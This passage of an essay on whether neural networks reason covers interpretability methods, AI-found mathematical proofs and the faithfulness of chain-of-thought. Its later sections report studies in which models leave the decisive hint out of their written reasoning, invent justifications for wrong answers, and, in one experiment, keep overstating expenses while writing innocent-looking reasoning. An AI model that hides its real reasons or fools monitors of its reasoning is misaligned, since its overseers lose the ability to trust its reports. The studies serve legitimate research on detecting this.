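It also matters how many cases an explanation covers. Taufeeque and colleagues' reading of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every board. They contrast it with Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which each explanation holds for a particular prompt. An explanation of one prompt, however detailed, has the same limitation as a single play of a game. Researchers have explained a few small networks more completely. For instance, Brinkmann and colleagues worked out in 2024 how a small Transformer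 finds paths through tree diagrams.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a loose enough definition of computing, a rock carries out every simple computation. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states as it warms up. If someone labels its state at nine o'clock "A or B", its state a minute later "not A", and the next one "B", then by that definition the rock has performed a disjunctive syllogism.

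David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the labels must also fit what the rock would have done in other circumstances. If the second state had been "not B", the third should have been "A", and nothing about the rock ensures this. He also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. Causal abstraction appears to meet both conditions, since its swaps test what would have happened in other circumstances, and each variable has its own part of the network.

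Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this isn't enough. The usual method applies a mapping φ to a layer's activations h, and only the resulting quantities, φ(h), need to be separate for each variable. The experimenter replaces the part of φ(h) that belongs to one variable with the same part from another run, then reverses φ to get back to activations. The definition allows any reversible φ, however complicated.

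Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its parts to be put in the same order as the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

Then for any algorithm that does the same task, some mapping makes the network and the algorithm agree after every swap. Roughly, this works because the activations still identify the input, so the mapping can take the algorithm's answer into account and set the new activations to make the network give it. The network need not use the algorithm's strategy for this to happen, just as the tic-tac-toe chicken didn't use the strategy behind its moves.

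An agent that always won at bridge BoxWorld could be using the source-and-sink strategy or the rule that counts colours. If both were written out as complete rules that produce the agent's moves, then, under these assumptions, mappings would exist for both, so finding a mapping would not show which one the agent uses.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like "Amy and Bob were in a shop, and Bob gave a book to", which should continue with "Amy". The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complicated mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small models that fail the task even after training. In another experiment, a network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, with the items equal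 in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear mappings, the comparisons within each pair seemed to become hard to find in the last layer, but with complicated mappings they seemed equally present in every layer.

### Which mappings should count?

The strictest restriction allows no transformation, so each variable must correspond to particular units of the network. A looser one allows linear mappings. For the sentences about names, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. A good test should behave this way, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this impression into a formal argument. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping would miss.

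Another approach allows complicated mappings but penalizes their complexity. Researchers who use probes have proposed several ways to do this, such as checking how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels, but haven't agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice has to depend on the case.

A mapping should also work on new material. Accuracy was low when the sentences contained names that had not appeared while the mapping was being learned, which suggests that the mapping had partly memorised its examples. Another check is to try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned strategy.

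The Sokoban results stand up well to this objection. Taufeeque and colleagues read single channels directly, so no complicated mapping could have done the computation in place of the agent, and their account let them make the agent solve a board far larger than any in its training. By the same standards, a claim to have found a disjunctive syllogism in a network would be most convincing if the mapping were simple and fixed in advance, and if it predicted what the agent did with unfamiliar alternatives.

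### How complete can an explanation be?

The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million weights, and large language models are many thousands of times bigger. Even for this small network, the researchers who studied it describe their account as partial, and they could find no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels.

Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain such models completely. One of them, at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with more direct practical use. Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most single neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of weights. He blames earlier failures largely on flawed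 network designs and weak tools. He reports that in an improved version of one well-known image network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. Even if researchers understood what each neuron responds to, they would still have to find out how the neurons combine into a strategy.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the more ambitious aim of breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that researchers increasingly need to find out why current models misbehave. Another is that they may become less able to rely on what a model writes, since Claude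 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore thinks tools that monitor a model's activations directly are more urgently needed.

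## Does written reasoning show the strategy an agent uses?

Reading what a model writes is much easier than reading its activations. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward language models for right answers in mathematics and programming, and these models usually write out their steps before answering. If the steps were the strategy, an observer could read the agent's rules, and the first obstacle that Clift and colleagues named would disappear. How closely the steps match the strategy depends partly on the kind of text. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, but not ordinary prose.

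### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, instead of an ordinary paper.

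In an argument game, the refuter would challenge the Riemann hypothesis by naming a zero, and the prover would have to show that this zero is on the critical line. The proof covers all of the infinitely many zeros, so it is an explicit winning strategy for one claim. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker, and everything the theorems depend on through a second checker that other people had written independently. Neither found an error. Rubinstein also explains why the theorems, as stated in Lean, amount to the Riemann hypothesis. This explanation is necessary because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

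The proof doesn't show how anyone found it. Alpöge says that he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then got far ahead of him. He has published a rough timeline of the discovery, but Claude compiled it afterwards, and he warns that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summary for the parts he knows least about. He also had Claude write the argument out in ordinary mathematics, which took more than 250,000 pages. According to Alpöge, the first theorem began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either greater or less than it. This is the inference of Chrysippus's dog, and it doesn't show how Claude thought of the rest.

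The checkers also don't distinguish the steps that matter from those that don't. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of the original. People are still working out the main ideas. In late November, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

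### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

An observer usually needs to see more than one play to rule out luck and memorisation. This proof rules out both, because it is far too long to find by chance and had no published predecessor to memorise. But one proof is not enough to tell how reliably a system finds proofs. Anthropic has described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and improved a related result instead.

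OpenAI has published better figures on reliability. In October 2026 it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried.

Clift and colleagues require a player to win almost always, and 6 per cent is far below that. But their agents faced only puzzles that had a solution. An open problem may not have one, and a mathematician who gives up on it has not reasoned badly. The number of wrong proofs among those the model offered is more relevant. In the first four days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. More errors may have remained, since only 42 per cent of the results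 came with a complete Lean proof.

Models did much worse on this measure in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians posed First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, models including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. An observer who took a confident, well-organised proof as a sign of logical reasoning would have been wrong about the other eight. An unreleased OpenAI model may have solved five, but The Stack, another news site, reports that researchers had prompted it along the way and had not kept clear transcripts. It is therefore hard to say how much of the strategy was the model's.

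A checker can hide the same kind of information. If a model can submit repeated attempts to Lean and keep whatever passes, every line of the finished proof will be valid, however many invalid lines came before it. Some of the credit then belongs to the checker, as it does in a game that blocks illegal moves. An observer judging the model would also want to see the rejected attempts. For its October results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives statistics on the problems attempted, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

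Who chooses the problems also matters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was selecting famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had, however, named the Riemann hypothesis as a test long beforehand.

### Reasons missing from the text

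A language model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes in ordinary language before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these steps include what decided the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model answered A only when given the hint, the hint had probably decided the answer, so an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

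Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six versions of the experiment, they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases, and often wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead. Someone reading only the text would have thought the models had reasoned badly about the question, although they had hardly reasoned about it.

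A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything, though. Written steps ought to matter more when the problem is too hard to solve without them. An earlier experiment supports this. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. The written steps changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on some school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

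Written steps may help a model for reasons other than their content. The addition experiment by Barman and colleagues showed that a model can reach the right sum while getting the prescribed steps wrong. Inserting a mistake into a step is a good test of whether the model relies on that step, because it is the written equivalent of swapping activations inside a network. Suppose a model writes "the left corridor is empty, so the target is on the right". If an experimenter changes the first half to "the right corridor is empty" and lets the model continue from there, a model that relies on this step should conclude that the target is on the left.

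A model can also write down a good plan and not follow it. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play simple video games whose rules they had to discover, and copied each model's reasoning into the conversation so that the model could read it later. The models took about as long as people to win a level for the first time. On later wins of the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after writing that a shorter one existed. One model went to a door, then to the key, then back to the door, although it had noted that it could fetch the key first. The moves of the first win were still in the conversation, so copying them may have been easier than acting on the plan. This habit was weaker in larger Qwen 3.5 models and almost absent from the DeepSeek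 models.

### Steps that do no work

Training can leave useless steps in place because reinforcement learning of this kind usually rewards only the final answer. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including remarks that made no difference. Suppose a model first learns to solve a type of problem by writing five steps and later learns to get the answer directly. Attempts with and without the five steps then earn the same reward, so training does not favour dropping them.

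Something like this seems to have happened when Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it according to a rule it had to discover, such as approving applicants who mentioned being Canadian. After training, Arditi made the model decide without writing anything first. Its decisions were much the same, though slightly less accurate.

Training can also make the text misleading. In another version, the rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income. A model that mentions income will usually argue that a high income is good, and so decide wrongly. If it decides correctly in 20 per cent of the attempts that mention income and in 50 per cent of the rest, training will favour texts that leave income out, even while the model is learning to base its decisions on income. This would explain why training sometimes made models mention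 the deciding fact less often, even though nobody rewarded them for concealing it.

Developers could penalise long chains of thought to remove useless steps, but this would also reward models for packing more into fewer words, which could make the text harder to understand. Penalising particular thoughts is riskier. In an informal experiment, a researcher rewarded a model for claiming larger expenses and penalised it for writing that it planned to overstate them. The model kept overstating them, but its written reasoning looked innocent. Deleting that reasoning didn't change its behaviour, because the model had learned to inflate the numbers in the prompt.

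### Brandom's game

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that reasoning requires more than producing the right words. Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, starts from Brandom's question of how a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. For Brandom, the difference is that the person takes part in a social practice he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

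In this game, asserting a claim means being entitled to it and ready to defend it. The player also becomes committed to the claim's consequences. In Sarkar's example, signing a job offer commits the employee to arriving at nine and wearing a bow tie. The other players keep score of these commitments and can challenge them. If the employee claims that the job also comes with a travel allowance, the manager may reject this claim, and the employee must then defend or withdraw it.

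Unlike in Lorenzen's game, players can challenge even an atomic sentence by asking "How do you know?" A sentence's consequences also depend on its subject matter, since "I accept the job" can commit a player to wearing a bow tie even though nothing in the sentence's form implies it.

Brandom uses "simple performers" for things that only respond to what is in front of them, like the parrot in his example. Rational beings can give and ask for reasons. Logical beings can also state the principles behind what they do, using words like "if". By this standard, an agent that eliminates alternatives perfectly but can't state the principle it follows is not a logical being, and perhaps not a rational one. Some critics doubt that anything could be rational in Brandom's sense without also being logical.

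Sarkar tries to fit reinforcement learning into this scheme by treating each pair of a situation and the action the agent takes in it as a claim, whose consequences are the situations that can follow. An agent that opens the bridge in BoxWorld would thus be committed to losing a key it needs. But losing the key is just something that happens to the agent. Nobody has challenged its choice, and it has no way to defend the choice or take it back. A marble rolling into a bowl has consequences in the same sense. The comparison covers how one move leads to another but leaves out the exchange of reasons, which distinguished the person from the parrot.

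### Would questioning work better than reading?

Language models can answer questions, and asking more than one can expose faults in reasoning that looks sound by itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned first.

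A questioner can also object to a step in the reasoning. Suppose a model says that the target is in the third corridor because the first two are empty. If the questioner points out that the light in the second corridor was broken, the model should become less sure about the third. A model that gives way to every objection would also respond correctly here, so the questioner should include some bad objections, such as that the second corridor is painted green, which should not make the model less sure.

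Passing this test would show that the model can assess reasons during a conversation, but not that those reasons produced its original choice, since its answer to "why did you do that?" is only more text. The questioner can test the answer by treating it as a prediction. If the model says it chose the third corridor because the second was dark and empty, the experimenter can give a fresh copy of the model the same problem with the second corridor unsearched and see whether it still chooses the third. Chen and colleagues did much the same when they removed the hints. Questioning is more useful than reading the model's reasoning mainly because the questioner can choose what to ask and check the replies against behaviour.

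### Reasons without words

If reasoning requires stating and defending claims, Chrysippus's dog does not reason, however it chooses a road, and no experiment with cups could change that. Brandom can use "rational" in this way, but the category of simple performers then becomes very broad, because it includes both the parrot that squawks at red things and any parrot that works out where a nut must be from seeing that another cup is empty.

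Experimenters can put some of Brandom's questions to animals without words. Jones and Call tested how sure chimpanzees were of a choice by offering them half a grape to give it up. Schleihauf and colleagues challenged a chimpanzee's evidence by revealing a stone that could have made the rattling noise in a box. An experimenter could answer that challenge by showing that the stone is glued down and cannot rattle. A chimpanzee that had lost interest in the box should then trust the noise again.

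A substitute for keeping score of what others claim is harder to find. Ryle's boy, who learned chess by watching, protested when his opponent made a forbidden move, and could have done so without stating the rule. An animal might similarly object when its partner searches a cup after both have seen that it is empty. But it might only be objecting to the loss of food, so the experimenter would have to make sure the animal lost nothing through its partner's mistake.
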